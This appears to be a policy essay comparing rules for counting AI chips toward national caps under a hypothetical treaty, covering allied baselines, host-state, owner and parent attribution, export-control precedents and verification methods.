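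Washington had other priorities, including covering all Russian nuclear weapons and dealing with the growth of China's stockpile, according to Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) supports strategic arms control between the nuclear states with the largest arsenals, which leaves France out. China also cites the size of its arsenal, and wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first. It has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of them, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

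In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, To Vima (2026) reported. He also announced a policy of "forward deterrence". Under it, French nuclear-capable aircraft could deploy temporarily to seven allied countries, though France does not plan to station its warheads there, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. These changes make any rule built on a baseline especially difficult to apply, because the stock is growing and France no longer discloses its size.

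Russian demands to take the British and French arsenals into account remain vague. They could mean seats for Britain and France at the talks, a lower American limit or a higher Russian one. Alexei Meshkov, a Russian senator and former ambassador to France, was more specific in December 2026, saying that future reductions should add up the total Western potential, according to the broadcaster Vesti. He also said that the British and French arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. His claim about France is hard to reconcile with CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026), which describes the new increase as France's first since 1992. Zubenko argues more convincingly that Britain and France also made reductions after the Cold War, but the superpowers cut so much more that the gap narrowed.

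The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no limits.

### A baseline for allied chips

Semenov's statement can be turned into a rule for chips, though no government appears to have proposed one. Allied stocks would stay outside the American cap up to a baseline, and growth above the baseline would raise the rival's allowance by the same amount:

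rival's allowance = basic cap + max(0, allied stock − baseline)

The "max" means that the allowance never falls below the basic cap if allied stocks shrink. Semenov's statement didn't provide for that case either.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States and China each accept a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents, and American allies hold 2 million when the treaty takes effect. The allies' stock then grows to 2.6 million. The table compares three ways of treating the growth, assuming that the United States and China both fill their allowances. Under the combined ceiling, the United States and its allies together may hold 12 million.

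| Millions of H100-equivalents | At signing | Allies ignored | Baseline and compensation | Combined ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Allies | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| China | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Total | 22.0 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 22.0 |

If the treaty ignores the allies, the Western lead over China grows from 2 million to 2.6 million H100-equivalents, while the other two rules keep it at 2 million. Under the combined ceiling, the United States offsets its allies' growth by giving up 600,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly what Washington refused to do with missiles. Compensation avoids that reduction but raises the world's total, because China may add one chip for each one the allies add. That might be acceptable in a treaty meant to preserve a balance, but it would poorly suit one meant to slow AI development.

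A chip treaty would also need a more carefully drafted baseline than Semenov's. He included submarines under construction, so after Britain's four, his total left room for five French ones, though France had commissioned its first only in 1971. If a chip treaty counted chips on order, allied companies could place large orders before the signing and cancel some of them later. A baseline date in the past would prevent this. The baseline should measure computing power rather than the number of chips. The treaty would also have to name the allies, because Semenov's "NATO allies" would leave out Japan and South Korea.

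Even if China's allowance rose to compensate for allied chips, the parties would need an attribution rule. Suppose an American company moves 500,000 H100-equivalents from Virginia to Britain. If chips count toward the host state, the American total falls by 500,000, and the United States can replace them. The allied stock rises by 500,000, and so does China's allowance. This compensation removes the relative advantage of the move, but both sides end up with more chips. If chips count toward the owner's state and the American company keeps the title, the move does not affect the count.

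### Allied companies and American command

Epoch AI estimates that American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so allied-owned stocks would start out small next to the American one, as the British and French submarine forces did. Their small initial size makes it easier to leave them out of the American total. Growth beyond that initial size is more contentious, because much of it would come from private companies.

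Treating NATO as a single unit was already an exaggeration for submarines, but at least governments decided how many to build. A British cloud company buys chips because it expects customers, and neither the British nor the American government decides how many. Under the baseline rule, its purchase would still raise China's allowance. American officials could reasonably object that a rival should not gain from a private company's commercial decision.

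The objection rules out treating the purchase as an American violation. It is weaker against compensation, which implies no wrongdoing and depends only on whether the extra chips strengthen the American side. They often could, because an American AI developer can rent a British company's chips, whereas the United States couldn't rent a British submarine. In that respect, allied chips may be more useful to Americans than allied missiles were, even though Washington commands neither.

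The same openness can make one-for-one compensation too generous. If the British company's customers are British hospitals, the chips add little to American AI development, but China's allowance still rises in full. If a Chinese company rents 100,000 of them, China gets the use of those chips and permission to buy another 100,000. The parties could exclude chips rented to the rival's own companies, but they would need reliable information about who the customers were.

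Washington can influence allied growth through its export licenses. If it used them to keep allies below the baseline, the allies would face a limit they had not negotiated. Britain and France had a similar fear in the 1970s, that a Soviet-American agreement would cost them American technology. They responded by looking into closer nuclear cooperation with each other, and allies short of chips would likewise have a reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

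## The case for counting chips where they stand

The host-state rule counts each chip toward the country where it is located, regardless of who owns or rents it. Chips in Britain would count as British whether a British or an American company owned them. The best arguments for the rule are based on the powers governments have on their own territory and on a draft treaty that relies on those powers.

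### Control over the ground

If a country goes over its cap, someone has to switch chips off or take them away. The host government can do both. Its police can enter the building, it can order the grid operator to cut the power, and its courts can authorize a seizure. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. The parent company's government can fine the company or order its executives to shut a site down, but if they refuse or stall, it can't send its own officers into a building abroad without the host's consent.

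Scher and colleagues mention a way to make quitting a treaty harder, though they leave it out of their draft. Countries could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. The idea makes sense only if, when countries use force, the infrastructure's location matters more than who legally owns it.

A large data center is also hard to hide or move. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the substations, transmission lines and waste heat show up in satellite images. Ownership can change much faster, because a company can sell the subsidiary that holds the chips, or transfer the title to a leasing firm, without moving any servers. Foreign ownership is also hard to trace. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study of how to enforce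 American export controls, warn that tracking chips after a foreign company buys them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

The argument from control has an exception for foreign military bases. Japan can't simply admit inspectors to an American base or switch off the machines there, so a sensible version of the rule would count chips on a foreign base toward the state that runs it. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers such places in a passage quoted by Scher and colleagues, which lets a member request an inspection on another member's territory or anywhere else under that other member's jurisdiction or control.

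### How the 2025 draft agreement uses territory

The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². To make those limits enforceable, it would give each party 120 days to find all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction and place them in sites declared to an international technical body. The party would then file a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction.

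Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are once they had monitoring and security equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. In the version of the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It, the domestic government and an international agency jointly oversee large sites.

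The draft contains no national quotas. The closest it comes to a cap is a power to limit the total number of AI chips produced each year, with no formula for dividing them among countries. Even so, the practical duties fall mostly on the host country. If the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, calls for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, the host must grant access within 24 hours. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove all covered clusters "from its territory" or disable them permanently. If Canada withdrew, this would include American-owned clusters in Canada. A government that let a foreign company run an undeclared cluster on its territory would also be in breach.

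Ownership still matters in some provisions. Article I allows only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and a party's "jurisdiction" could extend to its companies abroad. But the provisions that inspectors would use from day to day depend on where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that the benefit of centralizing chips is mainly about where they are, "rather than who owns them or uses them." They are discussing verification and do not say which country's total a chip should count toward.

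To turn the draft into a host-state cap, the technical body would only have to add up the H100-equivalents at each party's declared sites and compare the sum with the party's allowance. Clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would stay off the register, so the total would have to exclude them or include an estimate.

### Counting chips at declared sites

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech system that governments could start using now. Countries declare their data centers and keep a registry of the chips, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the registered chips is there. The sample can be small. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a random check of n chips finds at least one gap is about

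1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1,000 chips are missing from a register of 100,000, checking 300 serial numbers gives about a 95% chance of noticing.

Sampling from the register finds missing chips, which is what an export control officer worries about. But a country under a cap has more reason to hide extra chips, which this sampling can't reveal because they aren't on the register. Inspectors would therefore also need to pick machines on the floor at random and look for them in the register. The same formula applies, with f as the unregistered share.

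Inspectors also have to recognize fakes. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers were used to replace equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of company staff on arrival against those the company submitted in advance, test that machines work and examine the labels for tampering. A stronger check is to power on a chip and have it prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key. Inspectors could also demand that the owner ship particular chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, though a treaty would need a more neutral destination.

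Between visits, cameras and seals would show whether anyone had moved the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Video is easier to fake than a physical visit, so auditors would need to control the feed and ask staff to do unscripted things on camera.

Inspections also work better when owners have little warning. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a pending American bill provides only for "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to move chips out before the auditors arrive. Under the 2025 draft, a site gets up to a day's warning of a challenge inspection, but officials may watch the site during that time and search vehicles as they leave. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one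 party's territory.

### Finding the sites nobody declared

Even honest counts at declared sites would miss chips held elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald say the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program partly because its early inspections concentrated on declared facilities. A host country could likewise keep an accurate register of the chips at its declared sites while building an undeclared data center.

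How much this matters depends on the size of the hidden sites. The table uses an invented cap of 10 million H100-equivalents and shows how many hidden sites of each size a country would need to exceed it by 10%. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgments about how easy those sites are to find.

| H100-equivalents per hidden site | Sites needed to exceed the cap by 10% | Difficulty of finding one |
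|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 100 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 100 | 10,000 | Quite difficult below this size |

Missing a small cluster matters less under a cap than under a halt. Under the 2025 draft, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be serious, because it could reach the prohibited training threshold in about 12 days. Under a cap of 10 million, the same cluster would be 0.01% of the limit. To cheat by a meaningful amount, a country would need large sites, which satellites can see, or so many small ones that someone would probably reveal them.

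Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic about finding hidden sites. They thought the search might work for data centers with more than 50,000 chips, but that tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable. Tracking could also provide a second check on host totals. Every chip that leaves a factory should appear in some country's total, be in transit or have a destruction certificate, so any shortfall would be the number of missing chips. This check would be weakest for chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which would be 1% to 10% of the hypothetical cap.

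### Location signals from the chips

Chips could also report where they are. In delay-based location verification, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its built-in key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A reply after 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometers. Real signals are slower and take indirect routes, so the chip is usually much closer than that.

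An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive faster than light. However, a bound based on the speed of light gives a wide circle, and one with a radius of 300 kilometers may cover several countries. Export officials mostly need to know that a chip is not in China, but counting chips by host country requires the right country every time. Assuming ordinary internet speeds would shrink the circle, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that private high-speed fiber could then make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Dense networks of landmarks near borders would help.

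The method fails completely if someone extracts the chip's key, because another machine can then answer in its place. It also fails if someone takes over a landmark, and it can't locate chips in a crate or a warehouse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software versions as feasible in the near term but says strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. Scher and Thiergart expected that developing chips secure enough to withstand a determined state would take at least two years.

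Companies have begun to use a weaker form of location verification. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use the software, according to Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a tiny part of the world's stock.

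The Chip Security Act, the bill Rehman criticizes, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and location pings. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

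China would have little reason to trust landmark servers run by Nvidia for an American agency, and the software does not cover Chinese-made chips. For a treaty, delay checks would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

### Remote users, small hosts and non-parties

The most serious objection to the host-state rule is that a capped country can use chips abroad over a network. Suppose the United States has a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents and ten other countries have caps of 1 million each. American companies could fill the American cap, rent all the chips allowed in the other ten countries, and use 20 million. Similarly, counting American aircraft in West Germany toward West Germany under SALT would not have reassured the Soviet Union.

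This objection has a good answer if the treaty is meant to limit AI development as a whole, because the world total still can't exceed 20 million and inspectors can check what the chips are doing whoever the customer is. The 2025 draft works this way. Its research ban also applies when a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and each of the three governments must stop its part of the work. The answer fails if the treaty is meant to keep the United States and China roughly level, because counting chips where they stand does not limit either side's share of the chips abroad.

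A small host may object that its allowance fills up with machines its own citizens barely use. This would happen often, because American companies run so much of the capacity abroad. The host controls building permits and grid connections, so it can refuse a campus or charge for the space it takes up under the cap. Those powers help little with campuses built before the treaty. A country that already had such campuses would need a higher starting cap, or the tenant's government would have to give up part of its own allowance.

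Chips in a country outside the treaty would not count toward any country's cap, so companies could move there to avoid one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would generally bar members from selling AI chips to non-parties, and they suggest that members could also stop non-parties from renting chips remotely. A treaty with a cap could include the same sales restriction, but almost every chip-making country would need to join. Chips in non-party countries could instead count toward the owner's state. This would close the gap, but inspectors would have to trace ownership in the places where they have the least access.

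Taiwan would need its own provision. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles without being a party, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their draft has no national totals, so it doesn't need to settle which country's total includes Taiwan's chips, but a host-state cap would. Because China claims Taiwan as its territory, Beijing would have to choose between pressing that claim by counting Taiwan's chips toward its own cap and keeping the allowance for chips on the mainland.

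## The case for counting chips toward the owner or its parent

Counting chips toward the home country of the company that holds them would stop American companies from using up other countries' caps, but there are two ways to define that country. The owner rule uses the country where the legal owner is incorporated, and the parent rule uses the country where the owner's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If an American company builds a campus in Malaysia and its Singapore subsidiary holds title to the chips, the owner rule counts them toward Singapore and the parent rule counts them toward the United States.

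### Counting by legal title

The owner rule relies on facts that companies already record. Purchase orders and invoices name the buyer, and the buyer has one place of incorporation. Nobody has to judge whether a shareholder with 45% of the stock and three board seats controls the company.

Title also changes hands on a definite date. If a company in a country near its cap sells 50,000 chips to a company in a country with room under its cap, the sale moves them from one country's total to the other's. The treaty body could require notice of such sales even when the chips stay in the same building. The country where the owner is incorporated also has some leverage, because its courts can wind up the company and order the sale of its assets.

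However, an owner's nationality is easy to change. An American company could divide one campus among subsidiaries in twenty countries without changing who runs it. Small states with no AI industry could sell the unused room under their caps, much as Panama and Liberia register ships for foreign owners. A treaty could forbid transfers made only to shift the count, but inspectors would then have to judge a company's motives, and the rule would lose its main advantage.

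American regulators have been moving away from incorporation as a test. Export restrictions on a blacklisted company used to cover only that company and its branches, because BIS treated a subsidiary as "legally distinct." Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) calls this a long-standing gap. US customs officials have also adopted a stricter test. From 5 January 2027, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is Your U.S. Subsidiary A Foreign Importer Of Record (IOR)?* (2026), being incorporated and operating in the United States will no longer be enough for a company to count as an American importer. Most of its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, must be citizens or permanent residents, or it must own substantial American real estate free of debt. Customs officials have a different purpose, which is to ensure there are assets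 from which they can collect unpaid duties, but they too treat incorporation as weak evidence that a company is American.

### Counting by the parent's home

When a subsidiary owns chips abroad, its parent company appoints its directors, chooses which customers and models the chips serve, and can order it to sell them. Counting the chips toward the parent therefore assigns them to the country where it makes those decisions, and the count doesn't change when the group transfers ownership from one subsidiary to another.

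The parent's home government can also act on those decisions, because it can claim jurisdiction over its companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* notes that the United States and China have passed laws requiring their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. It also describes a proposal for governments to have data center operators keep records, check how AI companies use computing power, and enforce rules on those companies.

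A government can claim jurisdiction over chips abroad without controlling them. According to the review, actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments, and Washington would probably have to negotiate its claims with host countries. But a government under a cap mostly needs to stop its companies from buying too many chips, and it can do that with an order to headquarters.

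The parent rule stops at the top company and ignores its shareholders, which is sensible because a company like Microsoft has shareholders of many nationalities. The rule also addresses the complaint of small host countries, because a foreign company's campus would not use up any of the host's allowance.

Counting chips toward the owner or its parent would disadvantage the United States. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold at least 10.5 million H100-equivalents, or 70% of 15 million. That would exceed the hypothetical cap of 10 million even without other American companies' chips. The United States would need a higher cap than under a host-state rule, or its companies would have to sell chips abroad.

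### How Washington came to look past the subsidiary

US export controls have the most developed version of the parent test. On 17 November 2023, BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, wherever the buyer was located. An exporter therefore needed a license to sell to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to a Malaysian-owned company there.

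The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the diffusion rule of January 2025 moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from the section on end users to a new worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements, but it did not formally repeal the rule. Exporters then had to work out whether the older parent test had lapsed along with the scheme that now contained it.

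Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reported that some of the best American chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, may have reached Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. One anonymous industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, but Nvidia said it could not ship the chips because the Commerce Department had imposed the license requirement on it directly, in a letter. If there were 200,000 chips, each only as fast as an H100, they would make up 2% of a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents. A host-state rule would count them toward Malaysia, or whichever country they were in, and a parent rule would count them toward China.

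BIS settled the legal question on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 license requirement still applied to companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau if their headquarters or ultimate parents were inside them. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covered servers and other equipment containing the chips. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that Beijing criticized the move, though lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction.

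The guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). An agency that licenses sales can leave existing chips alone in this way, but a treaty with a cap would have to count them.

In November 2026 BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule and kept the parent test. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also said that the older requirement, which covers exports "for an entity" with a headquarters or parent in those countries, had always applied when such an entity bought the chips, directly or indirectly, even if they went to someone else. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the test by having a third party take delivery. BIS also gave the phrase another meaning, which concerns customers who use chips remotely.

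The new rule also applies the parent test in favor of American companies. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers and end users whose headquarters or ultimate parents are in the United States, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under a treaty with a parent rule, the American parent that exempts a chip from licensing would also make it count against the American cap.

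### The 50% affiliates rule

BIS has a second ownership test, known as the affiliates rule. The Entity List names particular companies that need a license to receive American goods. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions, and those attached to two other lists, to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more. The affiliates rule covers a much wider range of goods than the headquarters test, which covers only advanced chips and the equipment containing them. But it applies only to companies with listed owners, while the headquarters test applies to every Chinese company.

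The way BIS calculates the 50% is useful for a chip treaty. It adds stakes together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% reach the threshold. It also follows ownership down through intermediate companies. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal of rules, explains that a company becomes subject to the restrictions if its owners are unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of who owns them. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of X, and X owns 50% of Y. Y falls under the rule, although the listed company's economic interest in it is only

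0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

If the listed company owned 49% of X and X owned all of Y, the company would have a 49% interest in Y, but the rule would not cover Y.

The threshold also doesn't measure control. The rule does not cover a firm just because a listed company owns 40% of it and appoints its managers, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. BIS did advise exporters to be careful in such cases. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) lists shared board members among the ties that call for further checks.

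The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and in exchange China suspended its new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce. The rule returns after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension beyond continuing the earlier one.

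A government can bargain with an ownership test in this way because it controls the test. If the parties to a cap had defined national totals using the affiliates rule, the totals could have changed in November 2025 without any chip moving or changing owners. A treaty would therefore need its own definition of a parent and a procedure for amending it.

### How far host and operator totals differ

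The best evidence on how often data centers are run by companies from another country comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*. Its researchers searched for projects in 193 countries using Perplexity (an AI search tool), Google and industry databases, then checked their records by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

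| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic companies in other host countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies' projects were larger than average. Chinese companies' projects outside China made up about 1% of the total value. The researchers think they underestimated the Chinese share because public information is scarce.

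They then combined their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. Adding the American-run share of the remaining 46%, measured by investment, gives

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

The American share is 54% by location and about 76% when American-run sites abroad are included. For AI data centers, including those sites gives a share of up to 80%.

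The 76% figure only approximates the result of a parent rule, because it includes every data center in the United States, and a parent rule would subtract those run by foreign companies. On the other hand, it counts no project without an identified operator as American. American companies ran about 75%, by value, of the projects with a known operator. If they ran the same share of the rest, the total would be about 89%. The data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the review misses campuses announced since.

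A parent rule would affect some host countries more than the world averages suggest. Looking only at investment linked to American or Chinese operators, the researchers found 26 countries where all of it was American and eight where all of it was Chinese. The rule would leave some of these countries with very small totals, regardless of what they had built.

In the Oxford and Aalto researchers' account of compute sovereignty, the territory level corresponds roughly to the host-state rule and the provider level to the parent rule. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), mapped public cloud chips by territory alone, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*.

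### Split ownership, leases and loans

Joint ventures are hard to assign to one country because different tests of ownership can give different answers. Suppose a venture incorporated in Luxembourg owns 100,000 H100s in Malaysia. An American company holds 40% of the shares and appoints most of the directors, and two Japanese companies hold 30% each.

| Test | Country the chips count toward |
|---|---|
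| Place of incorporation | Luxembourg: 100,000 |
| Largest single shareholder | United States: 100,000 |
| Majority of shares, added up by country | Japan: 100,000 |
| Control of the board | United States: 100,000 |
| In proportion to shares | United States: 40,000; Japan: 60,000 |

Proportional counting would be easy to abuse, although it looks fairest and the shares always add up to 100,000. The American company could cut its stake to 10%, keep a contract to run the site and count only 10,000 chips while directing all of them. A control test is better where one company clearly has control, and proportional counting is better for ventures where nobody does. This combination would be less certain than using percentages alone.

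In a venture split equally between a listed Chinese company and a listed Russian one, both owners meet BIS's 50% threshold. More than one owner can trigger a license requirement, so BIS simply applies the stricter of their restrictions. But a cap that used "50% or more" would count the venture's chips twice. It would have to say "more than 50%" and add a rule for equal partners.

Under the parent rule, a minority stake too small to give control would not change which country the chips count toward. A foreign investor that bought 20% of an American AI company would get some of the profits and perhaps a board seat, but the company's chips would still count toward the United States. This is the right result unless the investment comes with a promise of computing time, which would give the investor's country the use of chips that no ownership test would count toward it.

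Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, make it unclear where the chain of parents ends. A Gulf government's fund might own 80% of a company headquartered in Texas. The company's chips would count toward the United States if the search for a parent stopped at the headquarters, and toward the Gulf state if it continued to the fund. Counting them toward the Gulf state is more accurate if the fund can replace the company's managers. A treaty would have to state that a government body can be a parent, and add together the stakes of separate funds that belong to the same government. Definitions written for private owners won't do this. The new customs rule, for example, defines a beneficial owner as a natural person, which excludes governments.

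Sale and leaseback is worse for both rules. If an American operator sells its chips to a company incorporated in Ireland and owned by a Japanese bank, then leases them back for five years, the owner rule counts the chips toward Ireland instead of the United States, and the parent rule counts them toward Japan. The American company still runs the same models on the same machines, so the main argument for the parent rule, that the parent decides what runs, does not apply here.

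The treaty could fix this by treating the lessee as the owner when a lease covers most of a chip's useful life. Accountants already make a similar distinction between leases that in effect transfer an asset and ordinary rentals. Chips on shorter leases would still count toward the lessor, so companies would write leases that fell just under the limit, and the treaty would have to include renewals in a lease's length. Some financing vehicles also have no parent in the usual sense, because a trust holds the shares so that neither the lender nor the operator owns them. Counting chips on long leases toward the lessee would solve the problem for most of these vehicles too.

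Chips pledged as collateral are easier to assign to a country. A borrower that pledges 100,000 chips normally keeps title and goes on using them, so they stay in its country's total. If it defaults and the lender takes the chips, they count toward the lender's country from the day title passes, which could put that country over its cap even if the lender is a bank with no interest in AI. A grace period of perhaps six months before the chips counted would give the bank time to resell them. Some older forms of security, such as the traditional English mortgage of goods, pass title to the lender at the start, so the treaty would need to ignore transfers made only to secure a loan.

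### Checking who owns a chip

An inspector would start with the serial numbers of the chips at a site and ask the operator for the purchase documents and any lease. These lead to the legal owner, and the owner rule then requires only the owner's certificate of incorporation. Under the parent rule, the inspector must also trace shareholder registers upward from the owner until reaching a company that no other company controls. Minutes of shareholder meetings, management contracts and the group's audited accounts help to show whether the largest shareholder actually controls a company.

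The new American rule for the five countries offers a model for reporting sales. An exporter that relies on the exemption for American parents must report each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, and the destination, product, quantity, TPP and date. A treaty body that received such reports for every sale could keep a running total for each parent. It would still have to survey chips sold before the reports began and track later changes in ownership, including takeovers of parent companies.

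The location of a company's headquarters can also be disputed. A parent might hold board meetings in Dublin while its executives and engineers work in Seattle. US customs officials look at a company's principal place of business, the location and intensity of its operations, its employees and revenue, and its physical assets, according to Legal 500's *CBP Expands Requirements For Foreign Importers Of Record And For Customs Brokers* (2026). Applying these factors would make it harder to move a large fleet of chips from one country's total to another's by renting a small office. It would also require judgment, and two governments subject to caps might reach different conclusions.

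Company registers are the weakest part of the process. They usually record who legally holds the shares, so a nominee holding them for someone else can appear as the owner. Some countries do not publish ownership data at all, and Mondaq's *Beyond The List* (2025) identifies this as a particular difficulty for exporters. Foley Hoag argued that companies could not comply with the affiliates rule unless their foreign customers disclosed their ownership up to the ultimate beneficial owner. A customer that wants the chips has a reason to disclose this, but it may also have a reason to lie about it. In 2026 American officials were dealing with allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, had diverted chips to China.

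The 775-project review could not identify an operator from public records for 53% of the projects, and the owner's ultimate parent is harder to find than the operator. Some of these projects were still only planned, so inspectors with legal powers would identify a larger share.

Under BIS's affiliates rule, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but can't find out how much, must resolve the question, get a license or qualify for an exception. A treaty body can't refuse to count chips that already exist, so it would need a default country for chips whose ownership is unclear. The best default is probably the host state. The host can demand the company's records and cut off its power if the company refuses. The host also has a reason to do so, because the chips use up its own allowance until someone proves that they should count toward another country. A company that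 hid its parent would then gain only if the host had room under its cap and was willing to use it.

Even with perfect ownership records, inspectors would have to visit the chips. Under a parent rule, checking the American total would mean visiting American-owned sites in Malaysia, Britain and every other country where American companies operate. The US government could order its companies to give inspectors access to their records and sites, but each host government would still have to let the inspectors into the country.

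## The case for counting computing power toward its user

A parent company that rents out its chips may have no control over what they compute, so the user rule counts them toward the customer's country during the rental.

### What the renter keeps

A company that rents a cluster for three months to train a model keeps the model when the rental ends. It can copy the model, improve it and run it on other machines. The provider has earned rent and the host country has collected some tax, but neither has gained the model. If governments cap chips to limit how much AI each country can develop, they should count computing power toward the country of the company that uses it.

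The host-state rule leaves out computing power that a country's companies rent abroad, and the owner and parent rules can too. If a Chinese company rents 1 million H100-equivalents from Malaysian-owned data centers in Malaysia, all three rules count that computing power toward Malaysia. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent on that scale.

The user can be hard to identify. A developer may rent chips to run a chatbot for people in a hundred countries. Dividing the chips among all those countries would be impractical, and the people using the chatbot can't take a copy of the model. A treaty could define the user as the company that chooses the software on the chips and controls the results, which here is the developer. This definition would undercount computing power for a country whose companies bought a lot of work done by foreign models instead of renting chips.

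### The remote access rule of November 2026

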